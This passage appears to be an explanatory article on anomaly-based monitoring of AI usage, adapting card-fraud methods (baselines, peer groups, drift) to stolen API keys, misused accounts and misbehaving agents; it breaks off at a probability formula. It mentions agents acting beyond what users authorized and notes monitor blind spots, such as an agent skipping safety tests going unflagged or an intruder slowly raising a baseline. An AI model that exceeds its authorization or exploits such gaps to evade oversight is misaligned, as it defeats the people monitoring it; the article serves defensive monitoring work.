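# Anomaly-based monitoring of AI usage when normal behavior keeps shifting

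## What anomaly-based monitoring is and how card-fraud systems use it

Anomaly-based monitoring is a way to find harmful activity in a large volume of mostly harmless activity. A monitor uses past records to build a statistical description of ordinary behavior, called a baseline. It then compares new activity with the baseline and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. Banks apply the method to card payments, telephone companies to calls, and computer-security teams to logins and commands. AI providers and organizations that pay to use AI systems can apply it to the requests sent to those systems. The method is hard to apply because ordinary behavior keeps changing.

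In February 2026 a Mexican software firm with three developers, which normally spent about $180 a month on Google's Gemini models, ran up $82,314 in charges within 48 hours. Tom's Hardware reported in *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* that a thief had apparently taken the firm's API key, the secret string that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. The firm described a 455-fold rise, but that compares two days of spending with a whole month's. Daily spending rose almost 7,000-fold. One of the developers calls the jump "obvious abuse" in TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*.

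Smaller jumps are harder to interpret. If an account's use rises tenfold overnight, the firm may have launched a product or started a large batch job, or a bug may be making a program keep repeating a failed request. A thief may also have the key, an employee may be reselling access, the account holder may have begun producing phishing emails in bulk, or an AI agent may be doing far more than its user asked. All of these can produce the same curve on a usage chart. In their review of the field, *Statistical Fraud Detection*, Bolton and Hand (2002) treat it as fundamental that statistics alone can seldom establish that a fraud has taken place. A monitor instead produces a suspicion score, which investigators use to decide where to look first.

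### Known attacks, unusual behavior and harmful content

Anomaly detection in computer security goes back to Denning (1987), whose model of an intrusion detector rested on the hypothesis that security violations show up as abnormal patterns of use in a system's records. Such a detector needs only records of normal use, not descriptions of attacks, so it can in principle catch an attack that nobody has seen before. Pattern matching instead raises an alarm when activity fits a description of known attacks, which experts write or a program learns from past cases. The research institute SRI combined the two in a system called NIDES, which kept a statistical profile of each user to catch impostors and also ran a set of rules for particular kinds of intrusion.

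Security researchers have long disagreed about whether anomaly detection or matching known patterns deserves more effort. Bolton and Hand cite an evaluation of intrusion detectors which concluded that developers should concentrate on new patterns. They also cite an opposing remark that most break-ins come from a small number of known attacks, so automating the search for those would stop many break-ins. The two positions are compatible, and card-fraud systems use both methods. Writers on intrusion detection often call pattern matching "misuse detection". That term is confusing in AI monitoring, where misuse means that a person or organization uses an AI system for a harmful or forbidden purpose, however it is detected.

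AI providers can also judge the content of a request. A classifier or human reviewer reads the request and the model's answer and decides whether the exchange is harmful, without needing the user's history. This works badly against stolen access. In 2026, Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a gray market of resellers, many of them supplied with stolen keys, whose customers are often developers looking for a low price. A content check would pass nearly all of these customers' requests because they are ordinary programming work. But only a content check would catch an account with steady habits that asks once, at its usual hour, for help with something dangerous, because the volume and timing of its requests would look normal.

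### The basic terms

An anomaly is any behavior that is improbable under the baseline, whether or not it is harmful. A baseline can describe one account, a group of accounts or a whole service. A monitor can compare the baseline with a single request, a day's activity, or a session, which is one continuous piece of work made of many requests.

Drift is change over time in the data a monitor receives, or in how those data relate to harm. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017), a study of more than 75 million online card payments from three years, names two causes. Cardholders change their habits, for instance by spending more and differently during holidays, and fraudsters invent new tricks, so a kind of purchase that used to be safe no longer is.

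A label records whether a past event was harmful or legitimate, as determined by an investigation or someone's report. The time between the event and its label is called the verification latency. Some cardholders read their statements at once and others much later. A bank treats an undisputed payment as genuine only after a waiting period (one month, in an example from Dal Pozzolo and colleagues). Drift makes this delay a problem because the behavior the labels describe may be out of date by the time they arrive.

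The base rate is the share of all events that are harmful. In the data of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, it was about 0.2 percent of payments. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate events that raise an alarm, which readers easily confuse with the share of alarms that are false. In an example from Bolton and Hand, one record in a thousand is fraudulent, and a detector correctly classifies 99 percent of legitimate records and 99 percent of fraudulent ones. Among 100,000 records, it flags 99 of the 100 fraudulent records and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. Its false positive rate is 1 percent, but only about 9 percent of the flagged records are fraudulent. That 9 percent is the alert precision, the share of reviewed alerts that turn out to be harmful. Cahill, Lambert, Pinheiro and colleagues (2002) note in *Detecting Fraud in the Real World* that where fraud is rare, a system may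 be much more likely to annoy an honest customer than to detect fraud.

### The five layers of a card-fraud system

A bank has milliseconds to authorize a payment but much longer to investigate it, so it divides the work into layers of control. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe five, modeled on a system their industrial partner runs every day.

The payment terminal first queries the card issuer's server to check the PIN, the number of attempts, whether the card is active, and whether the amount fits the balance and the spending limit. These checks don't use a baseline, and a payment that fails any of them goes no further.

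The next layer consists of blocking rules, if-then statements that investigators write by hand. The real rules are confidential, but a realistic example would deny any internet payment on an unsecured website. Blocking rules use only the information in the payment request, not the cardholder's history. They have to be fast and very precise, since every mistake turns away an honest customer. A rule that fires stops the payment but leaves the card active. This layer and the one before it run before authorization, while the later scoring layers run in near real time and can still block the card before the next purchase, as the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook explains in *Credit card fraud detection system*.

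After the bank authorizes a payment, the system adds a summary of the cardholder's history to the payment record. The third layer, scoring rules, uses this expanded record. For example, one rule assigns a fraud score of 0.95 if the card's previous payment was made on a different continent less than an hour earlier. Investigators choose these scores by judgment, and different experts write different rules. The rules also catch only fraud methods that someone has already noticed.

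The fourth layer is a statistical classifier trained on labeled payments to estimate the probability that a new one is fraudulent. It weighs many features together and can detect combinations that no investigator would have thought to write down. Investigators cannot read or edit it, and engineers can change its behavior only by retraining it, which they usually do once a day. The classifier learns what fraud looks like from examples of fraud, so it is not strictly an anomaly detector, but its inputs capture anomalies by describing how each payment compares with the cardholder's past. Purely unsupervised methods need no labels and treat whatever departs from the norm as suspect, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues report that supervised methods are far more popular in fraud detection. An AI provider with few confirmed cases of misuse is less able to use supervised methods, because it has few labeled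 examples to train on.

Human investigators are the last layer. In the simplified model of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, the system ranks a day's payments by probability of fraud and gives investigators the top *k*, where *k* is the number they have time to check. If they check 100 cards and 40 are fraudulent, that day's precision is 0.4. The investigators phone the cardholder, record a verdict that the model later learns from, block the card if the payment was fraudulent, and review the card's other recent payments. They can handle only a few alerts a day and may start ignoring them when too many are false. Some newer systems bypass the investigators for the riskiest payments and text the cardholder directly. This brings in more verdicts faster, but the Fraud Detection Handbook warns that it can make customers lose trust in the bank.

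### From a raw payment to a comparison with the past

A raw payment record contains only a time, an amount, a customer number and a terminal number. The customer and terminal numbers are useless to a model as they stand because their size has no meaning. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation* shows how to replace them with useful features, using simulated data. It replaces the customer number with six quantities, which are the customer's payment count and average payment amount over each of the past 1, 7 and 30 days. It also adds two flags, one for weekends and one for nights. For each terminal, it computes the share of payments that were fraudulent over windows of the same three lengths, but shifts those windows back seven days because the fraud labels for the latest week would not yet have arrived.

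On Sunday, September 30, 2018, one simulated customer made a payment of 27.90 at about 3:10 p.m. The new features record nine payments in the past day, averaging 61.60, 31 in the past week, averaging 57.98, and 91 in the past 30 days, averaging 61.51. The payment was less than half the customer's usual amount, but the day's count was about three times the daily average over the past 30 days. The payment was legitimate, so a rule that fired on the count alone would have produced a false alarm.

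The same customer's first recorded payment, 123.59 on April 1, was about twice the customer's eventual average payment. The features could not show this because each window includes the current payment. With no earlier payments on record, all three averages were exactly 123.59, so the payment looked typical.

Comparing each account with itself matters because the same act can be normal on one account and alarming on another. Fawcett and Provost (1997), who built a detector for cloned mobile phones at the telephone company NYNEX, illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*. Suppose half of a company's subscribers live in New York and half in Los Angeles, and criminals use cloned New York accounts in Los Angeles and cloned Los Angeles accounts in New York. A call's origin is useless for detecting fraud when all the calls are pooled, but it is strong evidence within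 any single account. Much the same is true of AI use. A thousand requests at three in the morning are routine for a company's nightly batch job but very odd for a lawyer who types questions into a chat window during office hours.

### Three targets and their fraud counterparts

A hijacked AI account or a stolen key is much like a stolen card. Fawcett and Provost call the general case superimposition fraud, because the intruder's activity lies on top of the owner's. In their invented example, the owner of a phone account calls from around New York, mostly in working hours, for a few minutes at a time, while the intruder calls from Boston at night for less than a minute. An analyst can easily tell the two apart. Fawcett and Provost note that the method works only if the owner's behavior is fairly regular and distinguishable from the intruder's. The thief's haste often helps the defender. Bolton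 and Hand note that someone with a stolen card typically spends as much as possible before the bank stops it. Unit 42 reports similar haste with stolen AI credentials. In some cases, thieves connected them to a resale service within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone stopped them.

An account whose holder misuses it is closer to a card obtained with false personal details, which Bolton and Hand call application fraud. In the telephone version, subscription fraud, every call on the account is fraudulent, so a baseline built from the account's own records would describe the fraud. Banks therefore compare new customers with other new customers. First-time cardholders tend to start cautiously, so one who immediately makes many purchases arouses suspicion. AI services have fake signups too, as Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* mentions, but the two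 cases are only loosely comparable. Fraud on a falsely obtained card usually surfaces when the bill goes unpaid, whereas someone who uses a model to write malware may have signed up under a real name and may pay every invoice on time.

Other account holders turn to misuse after months of honest work. The nearest equivalent in card fraud is probably bankruptcy fraud, in which genuine cardholders run up purchases they never intend to pay for. These account holders have a history, but the same person is behind the old behavior and the new, so there are no stranger's habits to detect, and the harmful work may look much like the honest work before it. Investigators can check for a stolen card by calling the cardholder, who will say that the purchase was not theirs, but a call is little help here because a holder who is misusing an AI account will say that everything is fine.

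A misbehaving agent has no close counterpart in card fraud. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as a web browser or a file system, and it misbehaves when it acts in ways that its user or operator did not authorize. Its credentials are valid, nobody has broken into the account, and the account's owner may have done nothing wrong. A dishonest employee is a somewhat better comparison than a card thief, and SRI meant NIDES to catch insiders who abused their privileges as well as outsiders. But employees tend to keep their habits for years, whereas an agent may get a new task every session and a new underlying model every few months. The agent's past records also come from the system under suspicion, and may contain the same unauthorized behavior, unnoticed. The monitor can rely on a record left by an honest party only when someone else has since hijacked the account.

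### Who can watch

The model provider has the widest view because it can compare accounts with one another and see requests and answers as they pass. It can also cut an account off. Okta reports that some AI providers already detect hijacked accounts, log the users out and remove the stored payment cards. But the provider usually doesn't know why an account's behavior changed, so it cannot easily tell a product launch from a theft. And when a customer's app serves thousands of people through one key, the provider sees all their requests as the behavior of a single account.

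The organization that pays for access knows its own launches, staff and batch jobs, and could often explain a tenfold rise in usage in a minute. But it may see the rise late. A family tire shop in Brazil faced a bill of about $14,000 after its Google Maps key, which was visible in its website's code, had also become valid for Gemini. In the forum post *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a member of the family writes that the billing data took ten hours to appear. At the Mexican firm's average rate of loss, ten hours would have cost about $17,000. The customer's own defenses may also miss the theft, because limits on each user inside an app have no effect on a thief who sends requests straight to the provider. In *~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key*, the developer was fairly sure that none of the app's users was involved.

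Customers can set some controls through the provider. According to Tom's Hardware, developers on Google AI Studio can cap the number of requests per minute or per day, and users of Google's cloud service can ask for an alert when spending reaches a set amount, though an alert only helps if somebody reads it in time. Unit 42 advises customers to set spending limits that also warn them of drastic departures from an established baseline, and to route all AI traffic through a central gateway that ties each request to a known machine. It adds that a thief who takes over a privileged developer account, and not just a key, can remove the billing limits and turn off the usage alerts and logging.

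The operator of an agent, who may not be the organization that pays for the model, can record which files the agent opens, which commands it runs and which outside services it contacts. The provider sees only as much of this activity as the agent sends back to the model. Because a command the model proposes may never be carried out, only the operator's logs can reliably show which commands ran.

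## Building a baseline: what to measure and whom to compare with whom

### How much activity to judge at once

A baseline can describe single requests, sessions, accounts or whole organizations, and the choice limits what a monitor can detect. Fawcett and Provost had no success classifying phone calls one at a time to find fraud. Honest subscribers occasionally make calls that look suspicious, and any classifier that flagged a significant number of defrauded accounts also raised far too many false alarms. So they judged a whole day of an account's calls together, which smoothed out much of the variation between calls.

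A single AI request is also a poor unit, partly because its size depends heavily on how long the session has been running. Coding agents send the earlier conversation back to the model at every step, so a request late in a session tends to be much larger than an early one. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. They measured usage in tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill, and found that the median request sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

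A session gathers all the steps of one task, which avoids this problem, but harm can still add up across many small sessions. Bolton and Hand describe the same difficulty in money laundering. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so a string of deposits just under that amount is suspicious even though a single one is not. Bolton and Hand distinguish four levels of analysis (the transaction, the account, the business and the ring of businesses) and say a system can examine several at once. An AI monitor that checked daily totals as well as sessions would detect an account that ran forty ordinary sessions in a day instead of its usual two.

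Totals for a whole service are usually too coarse to reveal trouble on one account. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of production traffic to language models, describes a workload in which 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90 percent of the requests. The other 2,383 averaged about 0.004 percent each, so an average one could multiply its requests a hundredfold and raise the total by less than half a percent.

### What to record

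The easiest data to collect are those the provider already needs for billing and running its servers. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 6.12 billion requests from about 315,000 users of a platform that hosts AI models. The main fields in its records are the time, the model, an anonymized user number, the number of tokens in and out, and some measures of server performance, none of which include what users wrote.

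Volume and cost are useful for detecting a stolen key or a program stuck in a loop, but much less useful for determining what work the tokens were used for. Agarwal and colleagues grouped engineers' weeks by the number of commits (saved changes to a program's code). Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, spending at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times spending at the 10th.

The ratio of input to output roughly indicates the kind of work being done. Nixon and colleagues found that a model popular for coding and agents received long inputs and returned short outputs, while a reasoning model produced much longer outputs. If requests made with the key for a shop's customer-service chatbot began to include very long inputs, somebody might be using the key to write software. The number of models an account uses also helps, because most users stick to a few and a key resold to many strangers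 would probably be used with more. But Nixon and colleagues also found a small group of users who sent many requests across many models, and suggest that these may be automated applications, proxies or agents, so using many models is weak evidence of resale on its own.

Connection times distinguish office workers from scheduled programs, and connection locations can show that an API key is being used in another country. Unusual times and locations can also have innocent explanations, such as a night shift or a business trip. Tracking both intrudes on employees' privacy more than tracking a monthly total, because together they record when and where a person works.

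A list of an agent's tool calls shows what it did and how much, and a monitor can also model the order of the calls. The gateway made by Coder, a company that sells tools for software developers, stores the model's reasoning when it is available, so an auditor can see why an agent called a tool. Records this detailed may contain customer names, passwords or anything else the agent read.

A person or a program has to read a request to identify its topic. The internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare is building a classifier that sorts prompts into categories such as coding and writing. In *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*, Lu, Johnson and Kumar explain that a jump in coding by an engineer may be fine when the same jump in a category new to that account would not be. They present the visibility of personal use as another advantage of the categories, though an employee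 who has asked a chatbot about an illness might object to it.

Privacy concerns and storage demands both push monitors toward sparser data. The Alan Turing Institute warns in *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* that privacy concerns may restrict what an organization can collect, and that query logs for a busy service could run to petabytes. Agarwal and colleagues report that providers don't share session content by default and that few companies record it themselves, so the organization that pays usually sees only token counts.

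### The account's own past, its peers or everyone

Comparing an account with its own past works best when the account has one steady purpose. Bolton and Hand note that cumulative spending on a credit card often rises in a nearly straight line, so a jump or a change of slope stands out. Some cardholders keep one card for gasoline and another for groceries, which makes any other kind of purchase on either card suspicious. A company can get the same benefit by giving each of its AI applications a separate API key.

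The JetBrains data support personal baselines over a single limit for everyone. Agarwal and colleagues found that engineers at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as those at the 10th, and that the heaviest users were largely the same people from week to week. A common limit would keep flagging those few people, while usage on a light user's account could grow many times over without reaching it.

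But a personal baseline can't distinguish a change in one account from a change that affects everyone. During the study a new model came out and within two weeks accounted for 45 percent of all token use. An engineer who switched to it would have departed from past habits, but so would many colleagues. One remedy is peer group analysis, which compares each account with others that have behaved similarly.

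*Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis* (Weston, Adams and colleagues, 2007) applied the method to about 4,000 real card accounts over four months. Each account had made more than 80 transactions and had been free of fraud for the first three months. About 6 percent suffered fraud in the fourth.

1. They reduced each stretch of an account's history to three numbers: the average amount, the number of transactions, and a measure of how widely the spending was spread over different kinds of merchant.
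2. They cut the first three months into eight segments, which gave 24 numbers per account, and put the segments on a common scale. An account's peers were the accounts whose 24 numbers lay closest to its own.
3. At midnight on each day of the fourth month, they computed the same three numbers for the past seven days, both for the account and for its 100 closest peers that had been active in that time. They skipped accounts with no transactions that day.
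4. They measured how far the account lay from its peers and flagged it if the distance exceeded a threshold.

The distance in the last step is the Mahalanobis distance, √((*y* − *μ*)ᵀ*C*⁻¹(*y* − *μ*)). Here *y* holds the account's three numbers, *μ* holds the peers' averages, and *C* is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the peers' numbers vary and how they vary together. With only one number, the distance is how many standard deviations the account is from the peers' average. If the peers averaged 20 transactions a week with a standard deviation of 5, an account with 35 would be three standard deviations away. The same 35 would be unremarkable among peers whose weekly counts ranged from 5 to 50.

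Fraud among the peers can distort the comparison, since a few accounts with extreme behavior widen the spread and make the next one look normal. Weston and colleagues therefore tried a version that kept only the 75 percent of each group's members that were closest to their own peers. They warn that some accounts have no peers that follow them closely, and they propose measuring this before relying on the method. They conclude that some card accounts move together closely enough to expose fraud, including fraud that doesn't stand out from the population as a whole. They had selected busy accounts, so the result may not extend to people who rarely use their cards.

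An employer could also form peer groups from job descriptions, as some employee-fraud detection systems do. But people in the same group may still differ considerably in how they use AI. The work measures available to Agarwal and colleagues explained only 38 percent of the variation in token use between engineers. Groups based on past behavior would probably fit better, but it is an open question whether AI accounts track one another as well as card accounts do.

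The third possibility is to compare each event with all activity on the service. Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) tested this against personal baselines in *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*. Their system, Banksealer, ranks online bank transfers for human analysts. For each customer, it records how often each amount range, time of day, recipient, country and internet address appeared in past transfers. It then scores a new transfer with a weighted sum of log(1/*f*) over these features, where *f* is the frequency of the new value divided by the frequency of the customer's most common value. The customer's most common recipient therefore adds nothing to the score, and a recipient one hundredth as common adds the feature's weight multiplied by log 100. If the customer has never used a value before, Banksealer considers how rare it is across the bank, so that harmless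 changes of habit raise fewer alarms.

Carminati and colleagues also built a second version that pooled all the customers into one model. They trained both on seven months of transfers from a large Italian bank with about 93,000 customers in the data, and tested them on the following month. The bank knew of no real frauds in the data, so the researchers inserted simulated ones designed with the bank's experts. The two versions detected the following percentages of them:

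| Simulated fraud | One model per customer | One model per customer, including customers with few transfers | One model for the whole bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief logs in from abroad and sends €10,000–50,000 to a foreign account | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Malware diverts €10,000–50,000 to a foreign account from the victim's own computer | 81 | 69 | 77 |
| Malware diverts the same amount to a domestic account | 45 | 30 | 18 |
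| Daily transfers of €50–100 to a domestic account for a month | 37 | 35 | 7 |

A large transfer abroad is unusual for almost any customer of the bank, so the choice of baseline hardly mattered in the first case. A domestic transfer from the customer's usual computer is unusual only by that customer's own standards, so in the second case the personal models found two and a half times as many frauds as the whole-bank model. When the test included customers with few transfers, the personal models lost much of their advantage, and in the second case they did worse than the whole-bank model.

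The location of the connection helped little in detecting fraud. When a thief used a stolen login to send money to a domestic account, the personal models detected 90 percent of the frauds if the login came from abroad and 91 percent if it came from within the country. The large amount and the new recipient were probably enough to reveal the fraud.

The small daily transfers were hard to find when judged one at a time. When Carminati and colleagues also compared each customer's totals over time with past totals, detection rose from 37 to 68 percent.

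Because the frauds were artificial, the percentages may not hold for real fraud. The comparison between the two versions is more reliable, since both were tested on the same frauds. The study doesn't show whether peer groups would have worked better than either version, because it tested only individual-customer and whole-bank baselines.

### Cloudflare's rule and three invented accounts

On August 5, Cloudflare (2026) described a rule that combines a baseline for each user with one for the whole organization. It works for organizations that route their AI requests through the company's gateway. For each user, the system finds the 95th percentile of session cost over the last 30 days, which is the amount that only the most expensive 5 percent of the user's sessions exceed. It flags a new session that costs more than twice this amount and also more than the 99th percentile of all sessions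 in the organization.

Lu and colleagues chose these thresholds by studying Cloudflare's own internal traffic. The vast majority of sessions there cost well under $10, the 95th percentile was $20 and the 99th was $200. Three invented accounts show what the rule does with those figures:

| Account | Its 95th percentile | Twice that | New session | Over the personal threshold? | Over $200? | Flagged? |
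|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with heavy use | $400 | $800 | $700 | No | Yes | No |
| Agent that always spends $5 | $5 | $10 | $50 | Yes | No | No |
| Account that barely uses AI | $0.01 | $0.02 | $5 | Yes | No | No |

The first and third results are what the designers intended. The engineer's $700 session is expensive but consistent with past use, and the 500-fold jump on the tiny account isn't worth an administrator's time.

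Lu and colleagues use the second case, a $50 session from an agent that always spends $5, to argue that fixed dollar limits fail and each account needs its own baseline. Yet the rule they settled on would not flag this session, because the agent would have to spend more than $200, forty times its usual amount, to trigger an alert.

Because the rule requires both conditions, a session raises an alarm only if it costs more than $200 and more than twice the account's 95th percentile. If an account's 95th percentile is below $100, the $200 condition alone decides, and the personal baseline makes no difference. Most sessions cost under $10, so this is probably true of most accounts. For them, the rule is equivalent to the kind of fixed limit it was meant to improve on.

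Lowering the dollar threshold to $20 would catch the agent, but administrators would probably have more alerts to check, because about 5 percent of sessions cost more than $20, while 1 percent cost more than $200. It might be better to set a lower threshold for agents with a steady record than for people. Cloudflare's gateway also lets an organization set a spending limit for each user, which would stop some of the sessions that the rule misses.

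The dashboard has a second, purely global check. It lists for review every user whose cost is at least twice the median, according to Cloudflare's product guide, *User Insights*. Over the five weeks at JetBrains, the engineer at the 90th percentile used 4.3 times as many tokens as the median engineer. This check would therefore flag more than a tenth of the engineers there, most of them presumably just heavy users.

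The personal baseline moves forward each day as old sessions drop out of the 30-day window. This keeps it current, but could also let a patient intruder raise it gradually.

### New accounts and shared keys

An account with little or no history has no reliable personal baseline. With only ten sessions on record, the 95th percentile of session cost is at or near that of the most expensive session. Under Cloudflare's rule, a single early session of $150 could raise the alarm threshold from $200 to as much as $300. If a thief stole the key in the account's first week, the baseline would partly reflect the thief's usage.

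When a bank customer has made only a few transfers, Banksealer scores a new one against that customer's own profile and the profiles of the most similar customers. It judges similarity by six quantities, including the number of transfers, the average amount and how many went abroad. If a customer has no record, it treats all the bank's customers as similar. An AI provider could do much the same for accounts with little history, and rely more on each account's own past as sessions accumulate.

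Newcomers differ from one another, though. Bolton and Hand note that people who transfer a debt from another card are generally less hesitant than first-time cardholders. Likewise, a company that switches AI providers may bring its full workload on the first day, and it would look like a thief if compared with hobbyists who signed up the same week.

Shared keys cause a different problem, because the account has plenty of history but that history combines several people's usage. Suppose fifty employees use one key and each spends about $10 a day. A thief who spends $100 a day raises the daily total from $500 to $600, an increase that a busy day could also explain. Judging sessions separately helps only a little, because anyone using the key can still spend as much as its heaviest users normally do without being flagged.

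A baseline for each person requires an identity on each request. Cloudflare's gateway groups all requests without one under a single anonymous user. An organization can have its applications label each request with a user number, or make employees log in before they reach the gateway. But this links everything a person asks to their name.

### Regular agents and irregular people

Lu and colleagues contrast an agent that summarizes support tickets every three hours with a person who works at odd times and has long sessions on hard problems. If the cost of usage doubles, that may signal a problem with the agent but means little for the person. A monitor should therefore tolerate more variation from people. A rule that applies the same multiple to everyone doesn't do this directly, but basing the threshold on the 95th percentile helps somewhat, because a person with a few very expensive sessions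 gets a higher threshold.

Many agents are less regular than the ticket summarizer. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that when coding agents repeated the same problem, the most expensive runs generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. In the expensive runs, agents tended to open and edit the same files repeatedly. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites a 30-fold cost difference between two identical runs, but reports only a 1.34-fold spread in its own experiments. A session that costs twice an agent's usual amount deserves attention if that agent's costs normally vary 1.34-fold, but would be routine if they vary 30-fold.

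Some of the variation comes from the task, so a monitor could build baselines for tasks as well as accounts. In the experiments in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, one eleven-cent trial run predicted an agent's token use on a new task, under other instructions and settings, to within about 36 percent. Without a trial run, the typical error was 161 percent. A baseline built this way would suit an agent that gets the same kind of job every day better than one that gets a new job each time.

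Treating agents separately requires knowing which requests come from them. Coder says its gateway can't be certain whether a human or an agent started a request. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex make this harder to determine by inserting their own instructions into messages marked as the user's. Giving each agent its own credentials is a more reliable way to identify it than guessing from its behavior.

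### Harm at an ordinary price

A cost baseline can't distinguish between two sessions that cost the same. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that an employee running a private business on company time and one sending confidential data out through a model look alike from the outside. A session that costs very little can also do serious harm. An agent can delete a directory with one command, and a short answer about how to attack a computer network may cost less than a cent. Total spending also wouldn't change if someone hijacked an agent and replaced its usual work with other work of the same size.

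Costs also change for reasons unrelated to behavior. A provider may adjust its prices, or a program may stop reusing cached input that was billed at a discount. The account then looks different even though its owner is doing the same work.

Cloudflare's rule also flags only increases. If an agent began skipping the safety tests it was supposed to run before installing new software, its sessions would cost less, and the rule would not flag them.

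## Keeping the baseline current as legitimate use changes

A baseline can go badly out of date within months even if nobody steals a key or misuses an account, because legitimate users switch to new models, hand more of their work to agents and find new uses for both. An old baseline produces false alarms when legitimate use has grown, and it can miss a thief's activity when legitimate use has shrunk, because the combined total may still look normal.

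### How fast ordinary use changes

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to more than 300 AI models from dozens of companies. The study used records of each request's timing, model and length, but not its text. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and the average answer from about 150 to 400. The study's text places this growth within the past year, but a chart caption dates it from early 2024, so it took between one and two years. An alarm threshold set at twice the original average prompt length would have ended up well below the new average.

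Most of the growth came from programming. Coding requests routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens of input, while other requests stayed short. If an account had translated documents the same way throughout, its requests would have gone from typical to unusually small relative to a service-wide baseline.

Programming's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 11 percent in early 2025 to more than 50 percent late that year. The starting figure is less reliable because OpenRouter had consistent topic labels only from May 2025. An automatic classifier assigned the labels based on up to the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25 percent of requests. Aubakirova and colleagues note that the sample covers only customers who agreed to share data in return for a discount.

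The share of tokens from requests in which a model called a tool also rose through 2025, apart from a spike in May. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the spike largely to one sizable account. Few customers are large enough to shift a whole platform's figures, but if OpenRouter had been updating a service-wide baseline automatically, this one's activity would have changed what counted as normal for everyone else.

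Agents then took over most of the traffic. According to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), they used more tokens than humans for the first time on February 6, 2026, and about seven times as many by the last week of September. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts their share a year earlier at 8 percent. Each month, OpenRouter sorts API keys into agentic, human and mixed groups based on behavior such as how often they call tools and how quickly requests follow one another. This keeps the groups current but hides some drift. A person who starts using agents heavily moves to another group, so the human group's usage may look steadier than that of the people who started in it.

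Costs and token counts can change at different rates, because agents send a lot of repeated text and providers charge much less for text they have already stored, or cached. OpenRouter found that cached text made up about 60 percent of agents' tokens in January and just under 90 percent in September. At its listed prices for the model Claude Sonnet 5, a million agent tokens cost about $0.51 when 87 percent are cached and about $1.00 when 60 percent are, assuming the same small share of output. The same work could therefore cost about half as much, and someone who stole the agent's key could spend nearly as much as the agent does before the bill returned to its January level.

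EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid token use rose 44-fold between the week of January 5 and the week of November 16, while spending rose only 7.6-fold. At a steady growth rate, token use would have doubled about every eight weeks and spending about every fifteen. Some of this growth presumably came from new customers, so the typical account's baseline probably moved more slowly.

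OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, which may make its traffic unusually changeable. But agents have also spread quickly inside at least one company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An employer can still ask an employee whether a rise in usage is legitimate, but the employee may not know exactly what the agents did.

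Anthropic also publishes a series of reports, the Economic Index, on how customers use its Claude models. Anthropic (2026) compared conversations from November 2025 with those from a week in February 2026. On its chat service, Claude.ai, the ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 percent of use. Personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent, partly because more casual users were signing up, and coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent. Students in some countries were on winter break during the February sample, so part of the fall in coursework was probably temporary.

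Coding was also moving from the chat service to the API, the interface through which programs use the models. Much of the coding on the API came through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which splits a job into small requests that Anthropic's classifier labels as separate tasks. A developer who switched from chat to Claude Code would therefore appear to be doing a wider range of work, even if the job was the same.

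### Daily, weekly and yearly cycles

Some changes in usage follow a daily or weekly cycle. Earlier editions of the Economic Index each used seven days of data, but for the latest, from June 2026, Anthropic sampled conversations continuously and could track usage by the hour. Personal use made up about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent on weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peaked around 5 a.m.

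Seasonal adjustment compares activity with what is normal for that hour, day or season. Suppose an office account makes 120 requests on a weekday and 30 on a weekend day, or about 94 a day on average. A Saturday with 120 requests is only 27 percent above the overall average, but it is four times a normal Saturday. The adjustment usually takes the form

expected activity = current level × seasonal factor,

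where the Saturday factor here is 30/94, or about 0.32. If the account's overall use doubles, the monitor can raise the level quickly and keep the factor, so it would expect about 60 requests on the next Saturday.

Day-of-week factors need more history than the overall usage level does, because a 30-day window contains only four or five Saturdays, and one unusual Saturday can distort the estimate. A monitor can combine Saturdays with Sundays, or estimate the Saturday factor from the account's peer group.

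Yearly events are harder. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about that common on the 15th and then dropped sharply. A baseline built from the previous 30 days would give little warning of such a jump. Data from the previous April would help, but only as a ratio to ordinary days, because the raw counts from a year ago would be far too low on a fast-growing service. It's also impossible to tell an annual event from a one-time event with only one year of records. Until more years accumulate, a calendar of tax deadlines, exam periods and holidays may be more useful than a statistical estimate.

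### Changes in activity and changes in what it means

Let *x* stand for everything a monitor records about a session, such as its length, time and tool calls. Let *y* be 1 if the session is harmful and 0 if it is legitimate. The probability of seeing a particular kind of session with a particular verdict is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y*|*x*).

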